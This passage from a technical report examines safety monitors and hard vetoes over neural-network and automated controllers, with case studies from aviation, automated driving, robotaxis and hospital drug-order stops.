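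Like Kapoor and colleagues, the team sets the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, but it uses trial runs in which the network failed. If the threshold is the lowest score among 19 such runs, the monitor misses at most 5% of failures. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires 999 failed runs.

The bound holds even if the anomaly score is useless, but the threshold then has to be so low that the vehicle is nearly always in fallback. Tolerating larger errors similarly means fewer fallbacks but more cautious driving all the time. Sinha and colleagues report a low rate of false alarms in simulated aircraft taxiing, where rain made the unprotected system leave the runway in all 20 displayed runs. The guarantee assumes that the trial runs are representative of later ones, that disturbances stay within known limits, and that the measurements the fallback uses are always accurate.

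Another approach is to overestimate risk deliberately. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) learns how a system moves between states, but gives each probability as a range. If a vehicle crossed the runway in 2 of 100 observed cases, the range might run from 0.5% to 7%. The monitor assumes whichever values in the ranges make the danger greatest. Its risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same observations, provided the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

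In most of the team's simulations, this monitor missed fewer hazards than the ideal one at every threshold, with only slightly more false alarms. In one test with two robots, a model that used single probabilities instead of ranges underestimated the risk in almost half the cases. The ranges stay wide where data are scarce, so the monitor causes more false halts in rare situations. The designer must also know which states matter. The monitor underestimated some risks when the team left out part of that information, and its results on the largest problems were far from ideal.

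*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) calculates the chance of staying safe for every state in advance. While the system runs, the monitor looks up these values and weights them by how likely each state is. If the model of the system is pessimistic and the estimate of its state is calibrated, the result provably doesn't overstate safety, so at least 90% of the situations rated 90% safe will turn out safe.

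The monitor was well calibrated in 500 simulated trials with two water tanks, 74 of which ended with a tank empty or overflowing. But the team couldn't prove that its model of the sensors was pessimistic, because the team had fitted it to average behaviour. A camera in unfamiliar conditions could violate both assumptions at once.

### What a designer should report

The rates of false halts and missed hazards should be measured on data that the designer didn't use to choose the threshold. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set one type of monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5% but measured 26.5% on new tasks. Missed hazards are most useful when reported as a share of real hazards, and false halts as a number per hour of operation.

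General detection scores can't replace these figures. In the same study, the monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of detection and timing, but none of 15 comparisons showed clearly lower losses than never intervening. A program that only counted elapsed steps even got a perfect score on one of the standard measures, because every failed attempt had run to the time limit.

Evaluations of detection delay should report both a typical value and a bad one. The road-works system in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* mistimed its warnings by a median of 1.3 s but a mean of 2.7 s, because a few were far off. At 25 m/s, a car travels about 33 m in 1.3 s and 68 m in 2.7 s.

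A halt may lose time, spoil a batch or put the vehicle behind at risk. For cars, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a false detection by the speed the car loses and a miss by the hardest braking it later needs. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² for half a second because of a false obstacle loses 1.5 m/s.

The demand rate, meaning how often real hazards occur, can determine which of two vetoes is better. Suppose veto A misses 1% of hazards and halts falsely once in 10 hours, while veto B misses 5% and halts falsely once in 1,000 hours. Suppose also that a missed hazard is as bad as 1,000 false halts. With one hazard an hour, the combined harm from misses and false halts equals about 10 false halts an hour for A and 50 for B, so A is better. With one hazard in 10,000 hours, it equals about 0.1 false halts an hour for A and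 0.006 for B, so B is better.

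## What have hard vetoes done in cars and aircraft?

Several of the best-documented cases of a fixed rule overriding a pilot or driver involve no machine learning. They show how a rule behaves once it has real control of a machine, but not how well it catches a neural network's mistakes. A late or needless intervention has the same physical effects whether a person or a network gave the original command.

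### The F-16's last-moment pull-up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a fighter aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. This can happen when a pilot passes out under high g-forces, loses track of which way is up, or concentrates on a target for too long. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into terrain, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these.

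Auto GCAS has no learned component. It uses the aircraft's position and motion and a stored terrain map to continually calculate the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now, by rolling upright and pulling up at about 5 g. The system takes over and flies the recovery only when that path is about to stop clearing the ground by a set margin.

The calculation resembles the warehouse robot's stopping distance. In simplified form, a diving aircraft needs a height of

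$$h = v\,t\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{(n-1)g}\,(1-\cos\gamma) + h_{\text{margin}}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\gamma$ the dive angle, $t$ the time it takes to roll upright, $n$ the strength of the pull-up in g, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 m/s in a 30° dive, an aircraft that needs one second to roll upright loses 100 m before the pull-up starts. It loses about another 137 m in a 5 g pull-up, so the system has to act at about 240 m plus the margin.

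The system could act earlier, but fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. In this example, acting three seconds earlier would mean taking control 300 m higher, possibly during a dive that the pilot was about to end. Air Combat Command, which manages the Air Force's fighters, therefore requires that the system "only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". According to Defence Blog, it works without any action from the pilot.

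Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves by the system as of late 2024, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. An undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, which is probably older, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. These counts are fairly convincing because an aircraft that triggers the system is usually a second or two from being unable to recover. They don't include needless pull-ups, so we can't use them to calculate a rate of false halts.

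Few vetoes have such favourable conditions. The ground doesn't move, engineers know how the aircraft performs in a pull-up, and the fallback takes the aircraft into open sky. The main weakness is the map, because a new tower missing from it can't trigger a recovery.

### What emergency braking prevents

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked, or has braked too gently. It overrides a person rather than a model, but many systems use a neural network to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. A fixed rule based on distance and closing speed typically triggers the brakes.

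The largest study of automatic emergency braking comes from a partnership of carmakers and the US government, which matched equipment data for 98 million vehicles with police reports on 21.2 million crashes (MITRE, *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, 2025). The systems reduced crashes into the rear of another vehicle by 46% in model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in 2021–2023, according to the same announcement on Business Wire. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, gives an overall figure of 49%.

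The study compares cars with and without the equipment, so differences between their drivers may explain some of the effect, but probably not a halving. But frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles fell by only 9%. A car ahead is large, reflects radar well and usually stays in its lane, while a pedestrian is small and may step in from the side. Darkness adds to the problem, and 77% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule that makes emergency braking compulsory.

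### Braking for nothing

Drivers call needless automatic braking "phantom braking". NHTSA investigated complaints that Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y slowed suddenly at higher speeds with nothing in the lane ahead. This happened while Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relies heavily on neural networks, was controlling the speed, so the problem wasn't limited to emergency braking.

NHTSA closed the case in 2026. It counted 45 reported incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first part of 2026, and found that the cars had stayed in their lanes and kept enough distance from the vehicle behind to avoid a collision. OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026) counts nearly 695,000 vehicles, mentions no crashes or injuries, and links the decline to software updates. Complaints are a poor measure of how often the cars braked, since owners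 may get used to a fault and stop reporting it. The absence of reported crashes is better evidence that the braking was usually mild enough for following drivers to cope.

A Honda case is harder to interpret. In *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), NHTSA opened a further stage of an investigation into about 295,000 Insight and Passport cars whose emergency brakes may activate without reason. Carscoops reported that Honda knew of 412 possibly related complaints, about one for every 700 cars. Honda said some customers may not understand the system's limits. Several owners said their dealers couldn't reproduce the problem and told them the braking was normal.

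A recording of what the sensors detected could settle many such disputes. While drafting the 2024 rule, NHTSA considered making cars store data whenever automatic braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. Volkswagen objected that judging whether the braking was justified would usually require camera images, which most current cars can't store. NHTSA left the requirement out but may reconsider it when it updates its general rules on crash recorders.

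### Two tests for false activation

The 2024 rule, FMVSS 127, applies to new cars and light trucks. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires automatic braking for a vehicle ahead at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h, and for a pedestrian between 10 and 73 km/h. In track tests over a narrower range of speeds, the car must avoid contact. NHTSA estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

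A system could pass every test of that kind by braking too readily, so the rule includes two scenes in which the car should keep going. In one, it drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate on the road, like those that cover trenches at roadworks. Some sensors are known to have difficulty with such plates. In the other, it drives between two stationary vehicles 4.5 m apart in the neighbouring lanes. In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking.

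Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public, wanted the braking limit to be zero. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to distinguish from wind and tyre friction, and is unlikely to cause a crash. A car that braked for one second at just under 0.25 g would lose almost 9 km/h and still pass.

Carmakers and suppliers raised a stronger objection, that two test scenes reveal little about false braking on real roads and that a company could program its cars to pass them. NHTSA agrees that the tests are only a baseline. It kept them to stop old faults from returning in new designs, and noted that it can still treat excessive false braking as a safety defect.

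That is a sensible use for the tests, but they can't measure a false-halt rate. If a car passes ten independent runs, its chance of braking falsely in that scene could still be as high as 26% (at the 95% confidence level). A perfect record on the steel plate also gives no information about shadows, bridges or parked lorries. As with the warehouse robot's sensor, false triggers too rare to show up in testing could still make up most of the system's activations.

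The rule may also push designers towards needless braking, since it sets only two tests for that and many demanding ones for missed hazards. John Bozzella, who heads the carmakers' main US association, said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, but the case went on hold the following month.

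Most manufacturers must comply by September 2029. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031 because 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The change isn't final, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* implies that it is. The public has 60 days to comment, and NHTSA has also asked for data on false braking and its dangers.

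Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Almost all new cars already have some form of emergency braking, so a delay would mostly affect performance at higher speeds and in the dark. Many pedestrians die in those conditions, but the evidence from the sensors is also weakest there. Without good figures on false braking in those conditions, it's hard to say which side is right.

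### The second without braking in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official report, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's perception software relied on machine learning, but several of the most important decisions followed fixed rules.

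| Time before impact | What the car's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected the woman, and the system labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The label alternated between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The label changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | The label changed back to "other", partly in the car's path, and the system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | The system placed her fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
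| 0.2 s | The suppression ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had been detecting her for more than five seconds, but each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions. It then treated her as stationary, or as something travelling along the next lane. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

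The measurements were therefore better than the software's interpretation of them. A rule that tracked the object's position regardless of its label would have had several seconds of sideways movement to use. A rule that only checked whether something was already in the lane would have fired about 1.5 s before impact, when the car was about 28 m away and needed about 27 m to stop at the system's braking limit.

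Once the system recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, to avoid a collision. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

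Auto GCAS also waits to avoid needless interventions, but only while the aircraft can still recover. Uber's pause started when the car already needed harder braking than the system would apply, and the car travelled about 19 m before the pause ended.

If a collision had still been avoidable within the limits after that second, the car would have braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually. It had no rule for braking hard just to make a crash less severe.

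Rough calculations from the recorded speeds suggest how much each of these choices mattered. The car travelled about 22 m in the last 1.2 s. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the start of that distance, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h instead of 63. With the limit on how fast braking could build up still in place, it would have hit her at about 50 km/h, so removing the pause alone would have helped only a little. If it had braked from the same point at 9 m/s², which police found it could achieve on that road, it would have stopped just short of her. These figures leave out the time that brakes need to respond, but also the chance that a slower car would have given her time to walk clear.

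Volvo had also built the car with its own emergency braking, which could have acted, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. In most of these runs the car didn't need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to pass. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic. Even so, a separate system designed for ordinary drivers might well have saved her.

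The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down at her phone until about one second before the impact. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak oversight of operators, and found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. Uber relied on the operator as the fallback, but its system did nothing to keep her attentive. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking available, let its own system brake fully to soften a collision, and stopped discarding an object's history when its label changed.

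### Warsaw, where the aircraft had not "landed"

An aircraft can also crash because a veto blocks the brakes. On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320, which had no learned component, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board.

Two of the A320's most powerful means of slowing down were ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Both are extremely dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's software blocked them until there was evidence that it was on the ground. In 1991, a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 during its climb, and all 223 people on board died.

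The spoilers could deploy only with at least 6.3 tonnes of load on each main landing-gear leg, or with the wheels turning at more than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only with the load on both legs. The crew expected a crosswind, so they landed slightly banked, right wheels first. The left leg stayed too lightly loaded, and the wheels slid on the film of water instead of spinning up. The left wheels did not come down properly until nine seconds later, about 750 m further along. By then the aircraft had used more than half of the 2,800 m runway, and the pilots had no way to override the lockout.

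The sensors correctly measured less than 6.3 tonnes on the left leg and slow wheel rotation. The designers had used load and wheel speed to indicate that the aircraft had landed, but these measurements were unreliable indicators in a banked landing on a flooded runway. To find this problem, the designers needed to test the assumption behind the rule, because testing the sensors more often would not have revealed it.

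The principle that a system should never need proof before it halts is hard to apply to aircraft, because the devices that stop an aircraft on the ground can destroy it in the air. Neither deploying them nor holding them back is always safe, so the designer needs another measurement. A radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, could help. Airbus later reduced the required load on each landing gear leg to about 2 tonnes.

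Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions after the warning of changing winds, which had led them to approach fast and touch down late. They also listed the aircraft's braking logic as a contributing factor. The veto therefore did not cause the accident alone, but it took away braking when the crew most needed it.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

In the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, the sensor itself was wrong. The plane's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used fixed logic with no learned component. If the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It added a command instead of blocking one, so it wasn't strictly a veto, but it could also override a pilot on the basis of a measurement.

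The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On October 29, 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21° too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

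Boeing had limited each movement to 2.5° of tail angle, spread over almost ten seconds. But the system reset each time the pilot trimmed, so this did not limit the total movement. If a pilot reverses only 2° of each 2.5° movement, the tail is 2° out of position after four rounds. A veto that can act repeatedly on the same evidence also needs a limit on its total effect.

The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew survived by cutting the power to the motor that moves the tail. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew also cut the power after a sensor failed, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died. Crews could therefore recover by switching the system off, but only if they recognised the fault and acted soon enough.

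Comparing the two sensors could have stopped MCAS during the Lion Air flight, when their readings differed by about 21°. Boeing's revised software makes that comparison and keeps MCAS off if the readings differ by more than 5.5°. MCAS also now acts only once for each steep-angle event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Two sensors aren't enough to identify which one is wrong, but keeping MCAS off is a good fallback when they conflict because the aircraft flies safely without it in almost all conditions.

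### The fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

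Learned perception contributed to the failure. The consultancy Exponent, which Cruise commissioned to do an engineering analysis, found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the woman, although her legs were still in view of a side camera. The car was programmed to respond by pulling over, which would often be right after a minor knock from another car, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause a second crash.

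The first stop was correct, and the car's next move caused all the harm from the dragging. Its designers had in effect treated pulling over as safe by definition. But a fallback that moves the car can hurt someone just as the original action could, so it needs its own check. After a collision, that check should require positive evidence that nobody is under or against the car, such as a clear view of the area. If the car can't get that evidence, it should stay where it is and call for help.

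Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. According to the recall notice, the fault was that a car could pull over after certain crashes when it should have stayed still. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it judged that the company had withheld information about the dragging.

### Robotaxis that stopped and stayed

Stopping can also cause problems, especially when many cars do it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

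Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm what it should do. The outage caused so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so that they could proceed with less help.

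The cars use learned perception, but there is no sign that it misread the lights. The problem was a fallback that worked well for isolated cars but relied on a limited shared resource. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team of 20 can answer 2,400 requests an hour and normally receives 2,000. If an outage raises the rate to 3,000, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and a car that requests help after the first hour will wait 15 minutes. This is a common-cause failure, because the same outage increases the need for help and overloads the staff who provide it.

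A fault in the fleet's own systems can have a similar effect. In the spring of 2026, around a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, some with passengers inside. The local police attributed the stoppage to a system failure. When that many cars stop together, they can block the roads that tow trucks and ambulances need, whereas a hundred independent stops over a month would be a nuisance.

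An operator should therefore test what happens when a large share of its fleet halts in the same hour. It could also let each car take a limited action without remote staff, such as creeping to the nearest kerb, but the Cruise case shows that the car must first check that the way is clear.

### Evidence, stopping and recovery

The cases differ in how good the evidence was, how much harm a needless intervention could do, and whether the machine could still recover.

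| Case | Learned component | Evidence | Cost of acting needlessly | Chance to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | No | Position, motion and a terrain map | An interrupted manoeuvre | Good, if the system acts in time |
| Emergency braking | Often, in recognition | Radar, camera or both | A possible rear-end crash | Usually good, since the driver can drive on |
| Uber, Tempe | Yes | Sound measurements, unstable labels | Violent braking or swerving | Almost none after the one-second pause |
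| A320, Warsaw | No | Accurate readings that didn't establish whether it had landed | Loss of the aircraft, if in flight | Poor, on a short wet runway |
| 737 MAX | No | One faulty sensor | Repeated dives | Brief, and only by cutting the power |
| Cruise | Yes | A misread collision | Injury to anyone near the car | The car had already stopped safely |
| Stalled robotaxis | Yes | Usually adequate, but waiting for confirmation | Blocked roads | Dependent on remote staff or a working system |

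Better evidence would have helped most at Warsaw, on the 737 MAX and in the Cruise crash, but it would have done little for the stalled robotaxis. In Tempe, the sensors had already collected much of the necessary evidence, but the software discarded part of it and then waited too long to act on the rest.

How dangerous it is to stop also depends on where the vehicle is, so fixing the response in advance is riskier than fixing the condition that triggers it. A car can use the same rule everywhere to decide that it must not continue, but whether it should brake, stay put or pull over depends on what is behind, beside and underneath it.

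These cases are a biased sample, because investigators write reports on crashes, while a car that brakes in time usually leaves no record. The crash statistics for emergency braking partly correct for this by comparing whole fleets, but they measure a rule that backs up human drivers. None of the cases compares how the same neural network drives on the same roads with and without a veto.

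## Should a person be able to overrule the veto?

The designer of a hard veto has to decide whether a person may lift the block. The pilots at Warsaw could not lift the lockout on their brakes. Pilots of the 737 MAX could switch off the faulty system, but this saved only the crew that did it in time.

A *soft stop* is a warning that the user can dismiss, so it is not a veto. A *nearly hard stop* blocks the action unless the user gives a reason or involves a second person. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, calls the method of lifting it "deliberately inconvenient". An *absolute stop* remains until the condition that triggered it no longer holds, and nobody present can lift it.

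The best evidence on whether people should be able to overrule a veto comes from hospitals, where fixed rules check doctors' and nurses' drug orders rather than a learned system's recommendations. The results therefore show how people react to a block, but not how well they would judge which is right when a rule and a model conflict.

### The warfarin trial

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a nearly hard stop on this combination. Strom and Schinnar's team ran the trial at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the stop or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who had ordered both drugs.

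The stop blocked the order and opened a window showing the reason. The clinician could drop one of the drugs, phone the pharmacy, or enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians chose the last option for only seven alerts. In the usual-practice group, the software recorded when the stop would have blocked an order.

The team counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts with the stop (57.2%) and 20 of 148 without it (13.5%). Because clinicians were assigned the stop at random, it very likely caused the difference. The stop worked best in the first three months and then less well, although a difference remained at the end.

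The 10-minute measure is crude because some pharmacists may have phoned later than that, so the 13.5% may understate the effect of usual practice. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* reports that 78 of the 83 reorders in the stop group were for warfarin. The instructions in the alert window said that clinicians could order warfarin if they discontinued the antibiotic, so some of those "failures" may have been clinicians following these instructions.

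Before the trial, the hospitals' ethics board questioned whether it was right to deny the stop to half the clinicians, because the stop seemed certain to work. The board approved the trial on condition that the team check for harm every month. The team found four patients whose treatment the stop had disrupted. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial.

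The four cases show that a stop can keep urgent treatment from patients even when clinicians have two ways around it. This happened to four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the stop (8%), but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The team also counted only delays it attributed to the stop, so there is no matching figure for delays under usual practice.

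The cases also don't show that the stop did more harm than good, because the trial didn't measure bleeding. The stop caused four delays. If it kept the drugs apart in all 52 patients, it prevented two or three serious bleeds, assuming one in 20 patients would otherwise have had one, or about ten, assuming one in five would have. The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists, and Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

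A hard stop can work much better if the user has an easy way to satisfy it. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by a US health agency, cites a stop that required a hepatitis B test before chemotherapy, which can reactivate the virus. With the stop in place, clinicians tested 99.3% of patients, compared with 40.2% without it, and severe flare-ups of liver disease became less common. Clinicians could satisfy this stop by ordering a blood test, whereas the one in Philadelphia required them to give up a treatment.

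### When people dismiss the warnings

Soft stops fail in the opposite way. In one review of 23 studies, summarized by AHRQ, clinicians dismissed 46% to 96% of drug alerts. Reviewers judged 29% to 100% of these dismissals appropriate, depending on the study and type of alert. The range was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts but 0% to 95% for drug interactions. A high dismissal rate can therefore mean clinicians are careless or the alerts are poor. Another review found that typically only 20% to 40% of alerts were clinically relevant.

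More alerts also mean less attention to each. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a health system where 53,106 pop-up alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or less than five seconds each. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a hospital with an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A clinician who dismissed 90% of those alerts at random would, on average, act on fewer than one of the about four significant ones. The hospital later cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted them more readily.

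Clinicians can get into the habit of dismissing alerts and then overlook correct ones, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026). Replacing pop-ups with passive notices is not an obvious solution, because *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) found that randomized trials supported only alerts that interrupt the clinician.

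A Shanghai hospital uses all three grades of stop. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's rules flagged in 2024. Doctors could ignore a reminder. After a warning, they had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and after a mandatory stop, they had to revise it.

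| Grade | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The grades covered different kinds of error, so the table doesn't show what would happen if the hospital moved a rule to another grade. Tang and colleagues also measured whether a prescription was stopped, not whether the patient was better off. Still, a reminder that changes one prescription in a hundred offers almost no protection and uses up attention.

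### Dose limits on infusion pumps

A smart infusion pump compares the programmed dose with limits stored in a drug library. Staff can dismiss an alert about a soft limit, but when a dose exceeds a hard limit, they must reprogram the pump or bypass the library.

Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analyzed data from 2014 to 2020 on 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes such pumps. On average, staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. Hard limits accounted for 68% of what the researchers call "good catches", but they counted every hard-limit alert as a catch, whether or not the dose was dangerous.

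Staff ran about 4% of the infusions outside the drug library, where its limits don't apply. The data don't show how often they did this to avoid a hard limit. Staff may therefore be able to bypass a limit that looks absolute without any check.

In a neonatal intensive care unit, hard limits blocked 160 attempts to give too high a dose, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum, according to *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*. It's hard to imagine a good reason for a dose that large, so an absolute limit does little harm. Staff dismissed 79% of the soft alerts about high doses, but they also changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after such alerts. A soft limit can therefore be useful near the normal range, where some unusual doses are correct.

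### Überlingen and the instruction to climb

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which has no learned component. If two aircraft get too close, it issues instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots normally still do the flying, so TCAS isn't strictly a veto, but aviation authorities had to decide whether its instructions or the air traffic controller's should prevail when they conflict.

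On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were at the same height on crossing paths near Überlingen, Germany. The controller, who was working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

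According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, TCAS told the 757's crew to descend 36 seconds before the collision. The crew reported this to the controller 23 seconds later, so he didn't know about it for most of those 36 seconds. BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent as the immediate causes. It also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

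An override is especially dangerous here because TCAS coordinates two aircraft, so a crew that reverses its instruction also removes the protection from the people in the other aircraft. If two aircraft start at the same height and follow TCAS, one climbing and the other descending at 1,500 feet per minute, they are 1,250 feet apart vertically after 25 seconds. If one crew ignores TCAS and stays level, the separation is 625 feet. If that crew instead reverses its instruction and moves at the same rate, the aircraft remain at the same height.

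Pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, and may refuse only if following it would endanger the aircraft, according to the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. The controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, notes that TCAS has more accurate altitude data than radar and reassesses its advice every second.

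Pilots don't always obey TCAS instructions, even though the rule is clear. IFALPA and IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international associations of pilots and controllers, cites a year of European radar data in which crews followed only 38% of instructions correctly and moved the opposite way in 34% of cases. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA not followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots in which 15% of instructions were not followed and 6% of responses were in the opposite direction. The survey figures may be much lower because pilots don't notice or remember every mistake, or because the radar study used a stricter standard. The most common reason pilots gave for not following an instruction was that they had seen the other aircraft. Seeing it can help, but at night a pilot may misjudge its height or look at the wrong aircraft.

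### When an override does more good than harm

The rule that weighs missed hazards against needless stops also determines when overrides are worthwhile on average. An override is right if it lifts a false halt. If a missed hazard is as bad as a needless stop, more than half of overrides have to be right. If it is 20 times as bad, more than 95% have to be right. None of the ranges for drug interactions in AHRQ's review goes above 95%, so overrides would not be worthwhile on average for an interaction that dangerous. Many interactions are much milder, and a lower share is enough for those.

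Whether people can reach the necessary share depends partly on how much time they have. Nobody can assess a blocked command in the moment before a warehouse robot would hit something, but a supervisor can walk over and look once the robot has stopped. The designer can therefore make the stop absolute but let a person authorize the restart.

The person also needs information that the rule lacks. A doctor may know that a patient with a recorded allergy has since taken the drug without trouble, or may want to give a supervised test dose of amoxicillin. The controller at Überlingen, by contrast, had less accurate data than TCAS and didn't know what TCAS had told the other crew.

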